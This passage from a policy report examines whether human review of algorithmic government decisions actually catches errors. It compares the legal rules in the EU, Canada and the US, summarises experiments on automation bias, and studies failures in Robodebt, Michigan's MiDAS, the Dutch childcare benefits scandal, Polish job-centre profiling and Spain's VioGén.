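The Treasury Board Secretariat's chief information office oversees compliance. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page. Under the questionnaire's current instructions, a higher impact level still calls for a more rigorous type of peer review and more human involvement.

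### Federal and state rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for American federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This would normally include a tool that largely determines whether someone gets a federal benefit.

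For such uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it. They must ensure that its operators are adequately trained, and provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where appropriate, people affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal. The memo replaced one from 2024 that also told agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable.

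The words "principal basis" create the same difficulty as the wording of New York City's law on hiring software. An agency judges its own system, and if it regards a score as one factor among several, it may decide that the memo's minimum practices don't apply, even if its staff nearly always follow the score. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice on certain grounds, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB.

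Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place, and the memo requires them to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The impact assessment must include an independent review, but the reviewer is someone within the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system. That arrangement would score 1 out of 3 for control of the auditor on the scale Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. The public depends mainly on agencies' own inventories and summaries of waivers to find out whether the agencies have complied.

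Washington State has a narrower law with firmer language. State and local agencies may use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". The law, in force since July 2021, defines this as review or oversight by trained people with authority to alter the decision. This definition covers the first of Green's three elements and, through training, part of the second. It doesn't address the third, because a trained official with full authority may still accept every match. The law also requires agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it for such decisions.

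### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that join it to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks. It covers AI used by public authorities and by private bodies acting for them, with an exception for national security. States must also ensure that people have effective procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects their human rights.

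The convention does not prescribe what a reviewer must be able to do. Its explanatory report mentions human review before or after a decision as one possible safeguard, which leaves each state to choose. The convention is much less precise than Article 14, but it is broader because it doesn't depend on whether a system appears on a list of high-risk uses. Each state must set up an effective and independent mechanism to oversee compliance, and must report periodically to the other parties. Individual claimants will mostly have to rely on the national laws that put the convention into effect.

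### Who has to show that the check works

| Rule | Who it binds | Decisions covered | What the human must be able to do | Who verifies it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers | High-risk uses | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | 2 December 2027 for new systems in listed uses |
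| Passenger-data judgment | National passenger information units | Automated matches of air passengers | Review each match against objective criteria | Data protection officers, regulators and courts | June 2022 |
| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Administrative decisions that a system makes or supports | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | The department, its peer reviewers and the Treasury Board Secretariat | April 2020 for new systems |
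| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Decisions based principally on AI, with significant effects | Oversee and intervene, as suits the use | The agency, which reports to OMB | April 2026 for the minimum practices |
| Washington State's law | State and local agencies | Significant decisions using facial recognition | Alter the decision | Mainly the agency | July 2021 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join | Public-sector AI that affects rights | Each state decides | A national oversight mechanism | Once in force for that state |

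All six rules require some form of oversight, but none requires agencies to measure how many of a system's errors their reviewers catch. They mostly require evidence of the conditions in which a reviewer might catch errors.

The AI Act comes closest to a general standard, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed in its technical documentation, but could complete it before any caseworker has used the product. In most listed uses, no outside body has to check the assessment before the system goes on sale. The deployer must describe the human oversight in its impact assessment under Article 27, but this description doesn't show whether the oversight is effective.

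Canada's 2023 text requires proof only of training, and only at Level IV. A department can show that every officer completed the course without knowing whether any of them has ever corrected the system. The American memo requires testing of the AI. An agency could include the staff who use the AI in those tests, but the memo doesn't require agencies to count the errors those staff find.

The passenger-data judgment provides the best evidence in individual cases. It requires each unit to have objective review criteria and keep records, so a supervisor can check whether a reviewer had good grounds to confirm a past match. The supervisor can also compare the number of matches before and after review to see how often reviewers reject the software's result. Someone would still need to check these records against the true facts, since a reviewer may reject the wrong matches. Green would also require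 evidence that human oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm.

The EU could move in that direction without amending Article 14. The Commission already had to write guidelines on the design requirements, and Regulation 2026/1744 adds deployers' duties under Article 26. The Commission must pay attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes them. It could explain in the guidelines that oversight counts as effective only if the provider has tested it with realistic users and the deployer has checked it again with its own staff and caseload.

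## Experiments on whether people catch a system's errors

Rules that require a human to review a system's output before a decision assume that the reviewer will notice its errors. Researchers have tested this assumption with paid volunteers, recruiters, bankers and civil servants, and by examining records of officials at work. The results range from people making good advice worse to child-welfare staff often disregarding faulty scores.

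### Three ways to misuse advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, the person doesn't recognise that the system has gone wrong. For example, a supervisor might not notice that a faulty program is approving duplicate claims. In a commission error, the person follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. For example, an official might refuse a flagged claimant without reading the bank statement in the file that explains the flag.

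Professional experience doesn't prevent automation bias. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because a machine gave it. People often forgive a mistake by another person more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm. Officials can also ignore a system's advice on a large scale. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment in every decision on release before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The judges may have had reasons for caution other than algorithm aversion.

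Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. For example, an official might accept a fraud flag on a foreign claimant but look for an innocent explanation when the same flag appears on a local one. The official's overall rate of agreement with the system could still look normal.

All three are hard to prove in a real office, because often nobody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider and an employer may disagree about what a fair outcome in hiring is, which makes it difficult to say whether the software has unduly influenced a recruiter. The paper describes expert testimony as the only workable proof for now. Experiments mostly avoid the problem by using cases whose outcome the researchers already know.

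### When the human knows no more than the model

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a risk score from a model about as accurate as those that American courts use.

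Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*prediction* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they still did worse than the score alone. Over their 25 defendants, 23.7% of them beat it and 64.1% did worse. Among participants who described their strategy afterwards, the ten who said they had followed the score completely earned the most on average, and the nine who said they had ignored it earned the least.

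The differences are less impressive compared with simple guesses. Someone who answered 50% every time would have earned 0.75, almost as much as the people without the score. About 30% of released defendants in the full dataset broke the terms of their release. If the experiment's defendants were typical, someone who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the people who had the score. Defendants' behavior is hard to predict, both for people and with the model.

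Participants were also poor judges of their own work. Those who felt more confident did slightly worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, which is not very surprising, because 25 cases give little evidence of how accurate such a tool is.

A more serious limit is that the participants were laypeople reading a few lines of text. The profiles contained the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex. A participant who overrode the score therefore had almost no information the model lacked, and could improve on the score only by weighing the same facts better.

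The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did an arithmetic task and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 human resources or banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair as an employee or borrower. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen candidates had performed.

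About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

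They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one candidate was two points higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the people who had none. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not check the models on a separate set of candidates, but this doesn't affect the result about the warning. That result is a bad sign for the AI Act's provision on automation bias, because knowing about a specific fault in the system did not make these professionals more sceptical of it.

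### Advice that fits a prejudice

Because both of Green and Chen's groups judged the same defendants, the researchers could measure how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with score − average estimate without) / (score − average estimate without)

The score's average influence was 0.61, where 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

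The effect was smaller than that percentage suggests. In these cases the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers analysed each prediction separately.

Participants also went above the model's score more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%), which made an upward change 36.4% more likely for Black defendants. Race had no significant effect once Green and Chen controlled for other facts. Participants were reacting to facts such as previous convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the model had already counted. Reviewers can therefore widen a racial gap without any prejudice if they adjust a score for facts it already includes.

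Gaudeul and colleagues draw on a set of Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants trusted the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

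In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This is one of the more encouraging results from people who do this kind of work, but its timing may explain it. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. It is unknown how long such alertness lasts. The test for automation bias also measured only whether officials trusted a computer more than a colleague, so an official who accepted bad advice equally readily from both would show no bias.

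*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study of the kind of bias found in language models, had 528 people screen job candidates. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants received no advice in the first round. In the others, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The team simulated the advice to control the bias, which it based on its earlier tests of three common AI systems.

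Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the group that the AI favoured, in up to about 90% of cases. The candidates were equally good, so the experiment doesn't show that a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. It does show how someone with no initial bias can fail to notice a system's bias, since each shortlist looks defensible and the pattern appears only across many shortlists.

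The European professionals followed the advice only loosely, but a small influence in the same direction on every choice was enough to affect their decisions too. Without AI advice, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and led to discrimination against Italians.

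Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that deciders followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This may have a simpler explanation than selective adherence. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with no AI as with either kind, so people who preferred men would have chosen many of the men the AI recommended anyway. On this evidence, the AI neither strengthened nor restrained people's prejudices. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presented the study as a reason to go beyond purely human checks.

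### Better than people, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 420 mostly newer papers. Both analyses express differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

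| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row usually gets too little attention, given that where the law requires an official to decide, the realistic alternative to an official with advice is an official without it. On average, the advice helped considerably, and this held across two largely separate sets of studies and two generations of technology.

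The second row shows a poor result for oversight, but automation bias isn't the obvious cause. If an AI is better than a person, someone who accepted its every answer would do exactly as well as the AI, so people can do worse only by rejecting correct answers. In the 2024 analysis, the losses did occur where the AI was better on its own (*g* = −0.54). Where people were better on their own, the combination outperformed both (*g* = +0.46).

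Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. Participants had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made per hundred cases, or 63%. In the hotel review task, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Agencies tend to buy a model because it seems to predict better than their staff do. Their reviewers would then be in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews, unless they have information the model lacks.

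The studies in both analyses cover doctors, students and online workers, and are not mainly about officials. Their results vary enormously. In the 2024 analysis, decision tasks showed losses. Tasks such as writing or making images pointed to gains, but too few studies covered them to be sure. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in 2026 where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they treat this as an idea to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

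### Officials who knew more than the model

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from the child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect, a caseworker gathers information, judges the risk and recommends whether to investigate. After making the recommendation, the caseworker runs the county's tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the report and the score, then decides. In the tool's first version, the highest scores made an investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to document the reasons. Supervisors still overrode the default for 21.0% of the children with those scores.

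For about the tool's first year and a half, a software fault made it display wrong scores for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, presumably because the rest of the report gave them reason to doubt it.

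Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same office in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every report that scored 15 or more and no others.

| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
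|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Staff rejected the tool's implied recommendation to investigate for 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. They investigated despite a lower score for 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children. (The paper prints 29.5% for the last figure, but its totals imply 19.5%.) In all, they departed from the hypothetical policy for more than a third of the children in each group.

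This figure somewhat overstates the staff's independence. Scores from 10 to 14 gave staff no clear recommendation, but the comparison treats them as advice not to investigate. Cheng and colleagues also used the corrected scores, which sometimes differed from the ones staff had seen. The large fall in the racial gap is measured against a policy the county never adopted. Compared with the period before the tool, the gap narrowed by only about two percentage points, while staff investigated both groups more often. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because children in the two groups may face different levels of danger.

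To find out how staff did it, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. In one case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, which the caseworker attributed largely to the family's long history with public services. The child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. In another case a mother of four scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems.

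Staff believed that the tool scored poorer families too high, because people who pay for private therapy leave no record with the county. Black families had more of these public records on average, so correcting for those records case by case would narrow the racial gap even if nobody was trying to. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions, when the office had a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the figures on race before asking about fairness.

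Whether staff were more accurate than the tool is disputed. The tool was better at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it on, such as whether the county would later remove a child from home, but staff were also considering whether a child was in danger now. The comparison is also difficult because the decision to investigate affects whether the county later removes the child, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the opposite decision.

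A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. Grimon and Mills studied an American child-protection service that randomly gave its staff a risk score for some reports and not others. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when staff had the score. The staff had not simply investigated more of the high-scoring families. Notes of their discussions suggested that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report. The trial is perhaps the strongest argument for combining a model with a human, because it measured harm to children and not just agreement with a prediction.

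### Judges who override

Judges also have information that a risk tool lacks, but most seem to use it poorly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happened when American bail judges overrode a tool's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant private information more and react less to dramatic recent events.

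An agency that looked only at the court's average would conclude that judges shouldn't override the tool, and would lose the contribution of the few who do it well. The study also measures the quality of overrides by defendants' later misconduct, though bail decisions serve other purposes too.

Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk assessment in only some cases. Providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A follow-up analysis found that the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have reduced accuracy.

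Human oversight can also widen racial gaps, unlike in Allegheny. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings, where judges disagreed with an algorithm's recommendations more often for certain types of defendant. The judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the recommendations and their own decisions before they had the tool.

Seeing a risk score may also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, note that many public decisions have to balance risk against other goals. In their experiments on pretrial release and lending, people who saw risk scores became more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on the experiments. A judge who predicts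 more accurately but gives less weight to a defendant's liberty has not necessarily made a better decision, and comparing error rates wouldn't reveal that change.

### Feedback and time

Private information explains much of the contrast between the laboratory and Allegheny, but it can't explain why judges in the same court differ so much. Feedback may be part of the explanation. A caseworker in Allegheny described a family that the office had just investigated and found to be coping well. When an anonymous caller repeated the allegation, the tool still gave a high score, and the caseworker could see why it was wrong. Bail judges hear about people they released who then committed a crime, but much less about people they detained who would have behaved well if released, so they can easily give too much weight to one shocking case.

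Thirteen of the European professionals took part in follow-up discussions. They said that without feedback on their own or the AI's performance, they couldn't judge whether the final decisions were good. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. When an employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first, so some professionals who seemed to miss discrimination may have noticed it but believed that correcting it wasn't their job.

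EDPS adds that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. Paid participants in an experiment risk a few cents, whereas a caseworker who clears a family may have to answer for a child's death. Officials may therefore accept high scores more readily than participants do, though the Allegheny supervisors evidently still felt able to reject them.

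The time people spent on each case also differed. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished the whole exercise, including a tutorial, two surveys and 25 defendants, in 12 minutes or less, which left them under half a minute for each defendant. Caseworkers in Allegheny took phone calls, searched county records and discussed difficult reports across their desks. Workload is a likely cause of the different results, but neither study tested this by varying the time people had.

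### Whether explanations help

The evidence that people catch more errors when a system explains itself is weaker than the idea's popularity among designers suggests. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results. The EDPS's recommendation to show reviewers confidence levels seems sensible, but on this evidence it won't achieve much alone.

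The 2026 analysis is more favourable to explanations. People using generative AI improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Explanations might help people think, or they might persuade people to accept the AI's advice more often. If the AI is usually right, accepting its advice more often will improve people's average performance, even if they catch none of its mistakes. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to report separately what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

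The European hiring and lending experiment gives a reason to suspect that the explanation persuaded professionals, or at least that they were indifferent to what it showed. The screen gave an accurate, easy-to-read explanation of how each characteristic had affected a candidate's grade. With the generic AI, a professional could see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female", which is the kind of fault an overseer is supposed to catch. The professionals had already read a warning about discrimination, but they still followed this AI as often as the fair one.

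This kind of explanation also covers only the information the model used. In Allegheny, a list of the factors behind the score of 20 would have shown the family's long history with public services, but not that the child was in custody.

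## How human checks failed in government programmes

Staff in Allegheny could find out that a child was already in custody and act on it. In several other government programmes, officials had too little time to look for such facts, had good reasons not to act on them, or no longer took part in the decision. Inquiries, courts, auditors and researchers have shown what went wrong with the human check in these programmes. Most of the programmes had more than one weakness.

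### Too little time to disagree

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their supposed "employment potential". The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile. This excluded them from the regular programmes, and job centres seldom ran the special programmes meant for them.

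The tool had 24 questions. The software answered eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a counsellor answered the other 16 after interviewing the person. The software then added up the points and assigned a profile, which the counsellor could change. According to ministry data, 49.3% of counsellors changed at least one profile, but only 0.58% of all profiles were changed. Later research still put the share below 4%.

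A counsellor had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept one, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, but also to staff's fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the change. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and one short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 a day. In 2015, 69% of interviews nationwide took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

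The override rate understates how much influence the counsellors had, because they could also steer the result through the answers they chose. The question about obstacles to work offered 22 answers, and homelessness wasn't among them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if it seemed to be hygiene. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Counsellors had to justify a change of profile in writing, but not their choice of answer. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from the unemployed to prevent cheating, so the unemployed couldn't correct a wrong answer.

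Even with an hour for each interview, a counsellor would have struggled to show that a profile was wrong. The ministry had set the point boundaries to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and it later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The profiles therefore reflected how the ministry wanted to share out its budget, and a counsellor had no later outcome to check them against.

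The law also gave counsellors no clear right to disagree with the computer's result. Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), a notice to parliament from Poland's constitutional court, points out that the legislation left open whether that result was binding. Only the software and its handbook provided for correcting it. The court wanted legislation to settle this, because a fully automated decision would need extra safeguards. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had also found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the government abolished it in 2019.

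### Review taken out of the process

Australia's Robodebt scheme was designed so that officials would rarely have to deal with a case at all, whereas Polish counsellors met the people they profiled. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview by the public inquiry into the scheme. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply exact payment details. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

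Robodebt treated the tax record as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, which could be the whole financial year. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly declare no income while on benefit. Spread over 26 fortnights, the A$13,000 they earned averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate A$500 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. An officer who followed the old procedure would have found the mistake from the employer's payment details.

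The department didn't want officers to follow the old procedure, because the expected savings depended on avoiding that work. It planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old rate. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters and told officers to send people to the website. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that the system would raise most debts without hearing from the person.

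Accounts differ on how far staff reviewed the debts, partly because the name Robodebt covers several versions. Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists four between 2015 and 2019, and BTW Media notes that later ones involved more staff. According to the Royal Commission, staff handled cases manually in the first version, in 2015, but still relied on the tax record to raise a debt when the recipient didn't respond. The earlier procedure had protected recipients by requiring officers to find evidence, and once that duty was gone, having an officer handle the case did little for them.

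The Commission concluded that the scheme's automation and removal of human intervention were "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. About 526,000 people received debt notices, and the Commission linked the scheme to at least two suicides.

Targets made the scheme hard to correct. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that Karen Harfield, a former general manager for customer compliance, told the Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget required more interventions. Individual officers may also have had targets. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer describes having to finalise three reviews a day and 15 a week, but the department denies setting a required number. Even without individual quotas, the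 budget target gave managers a reason to avoid careful review, which takes longer and finds fewer debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes, and a proper way for managers to respond to what staff tell them. Officers who handled calls were well placed to notice that the debts were wrong, but they could not change the rule that produced them.

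In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. If an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people who had stopped claiming no longer checked. MiDAS could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud, and the agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

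The agency later re-examined the fraud findings from the system's first two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. This is one of the few programmes with error rates for both kinds of decision. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But staff still helped to produce nearly 10,000 false findings, so a requirement for "some" involvement can achieve little. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

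### Suspicion passed on with the flag

In Michigan and Australia, the main problem was that hardly anyone looked at the evidence. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority did look at parents' files, but often treated the parents as suspects from the start.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewers received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

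A reviewer who knows that a file is suspicious, but not why, has no particular fact to check, so they naturally ask for everything and look for any fault. Parents had to produce contracts, invoices, proof of payment and records of childcare hours, sometimes for several years. If an honest parent's file contains 50 documents, each with a 2% chance of some defect, such as a missing signature, the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A reviewer who treats any defect as confirmation will therefore confirm most flags on honest parents, and the model will appear accurate.

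The authority interpreted the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole year's benefit over a small defect, so a parent who couldn't prove payment of a few hundred euros might have to repay many thousands. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament for the strict legislation and the administrative courts for upholding the strict interpretation for years. Although judges are among the most independent reviewers in a legal system, appealing to them was therefore little help to parents.

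Suspicion also came from sources other than the model. Investigators targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and stopped their payments before establishing what each family had done. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. The tax authority also kept a list of possible fraudsters. The data protection authority fined it €3.7 million over the list in 2022, partly because the list contained inaccurate and outdated information. An official who finds a name on such a list may take it as independent support for a new flag, even when both come from the same unproven suspicion.

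The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Several kinds of suspicion affected the same parents, so it isn't possible to say how much of the harm the model caused. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection less discriminatory, but parents it selected for other reasons would still have faced the same search for defects.

### Deferring to a low score

False positives caused the harm in those benefit programmes, but in a system that decides who gets protection, a score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake.

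Police in Spain have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire, and the software returns a risk level, which guides how much protection she gets. In the versions used until recently, the levels ran from negligible to extreme. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. Officers accepted the software's level in about 95% of cases.

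Eticas, the firm that audited the Barcelona employment agency, published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* in 2022. The audit used public figures and interviews because Eticas had no access to the ministry's data. Eticas saw the 95% acceptance rate as a sign that officers relied too heavily on the software, but the rate can't prove this because it doesn't show how many of the accepted levels were wrong. An officer who disagreed could also have adjusted the questionnaire answers, as Polish counsellors did, and the record would still show agreement.

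In 2024 The New York Times reported on a review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. This figure is hard to interpret because the software gives most women one of these ratings, so many of the deaths would fall among them even if it ranked cases fairly well. It is still worrying, because an officer had met each of these women and could have raised her rating. The figures describe the version of VioGén used before January 2025, when Spain's interior ministry introduced a revised one.

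An officer might defer to the software because raising a woman's risk level requires a justification and uses police time that another woman may need. An officer who accepts a low level can also point out that the software assigned it if the woman is attacked. Experience doesn't necessarily correct the habit, since most women with a low score are not attacked again, and the officer may never hear about those who move away or stop reporting.

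Similar concerns arose in Britain over the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which, according to the EDPS, Durham police deployed in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers formally decided who could join a rehabilitation programme, but observers said officers often followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the Spanish figure because it doesn't include an override rate.

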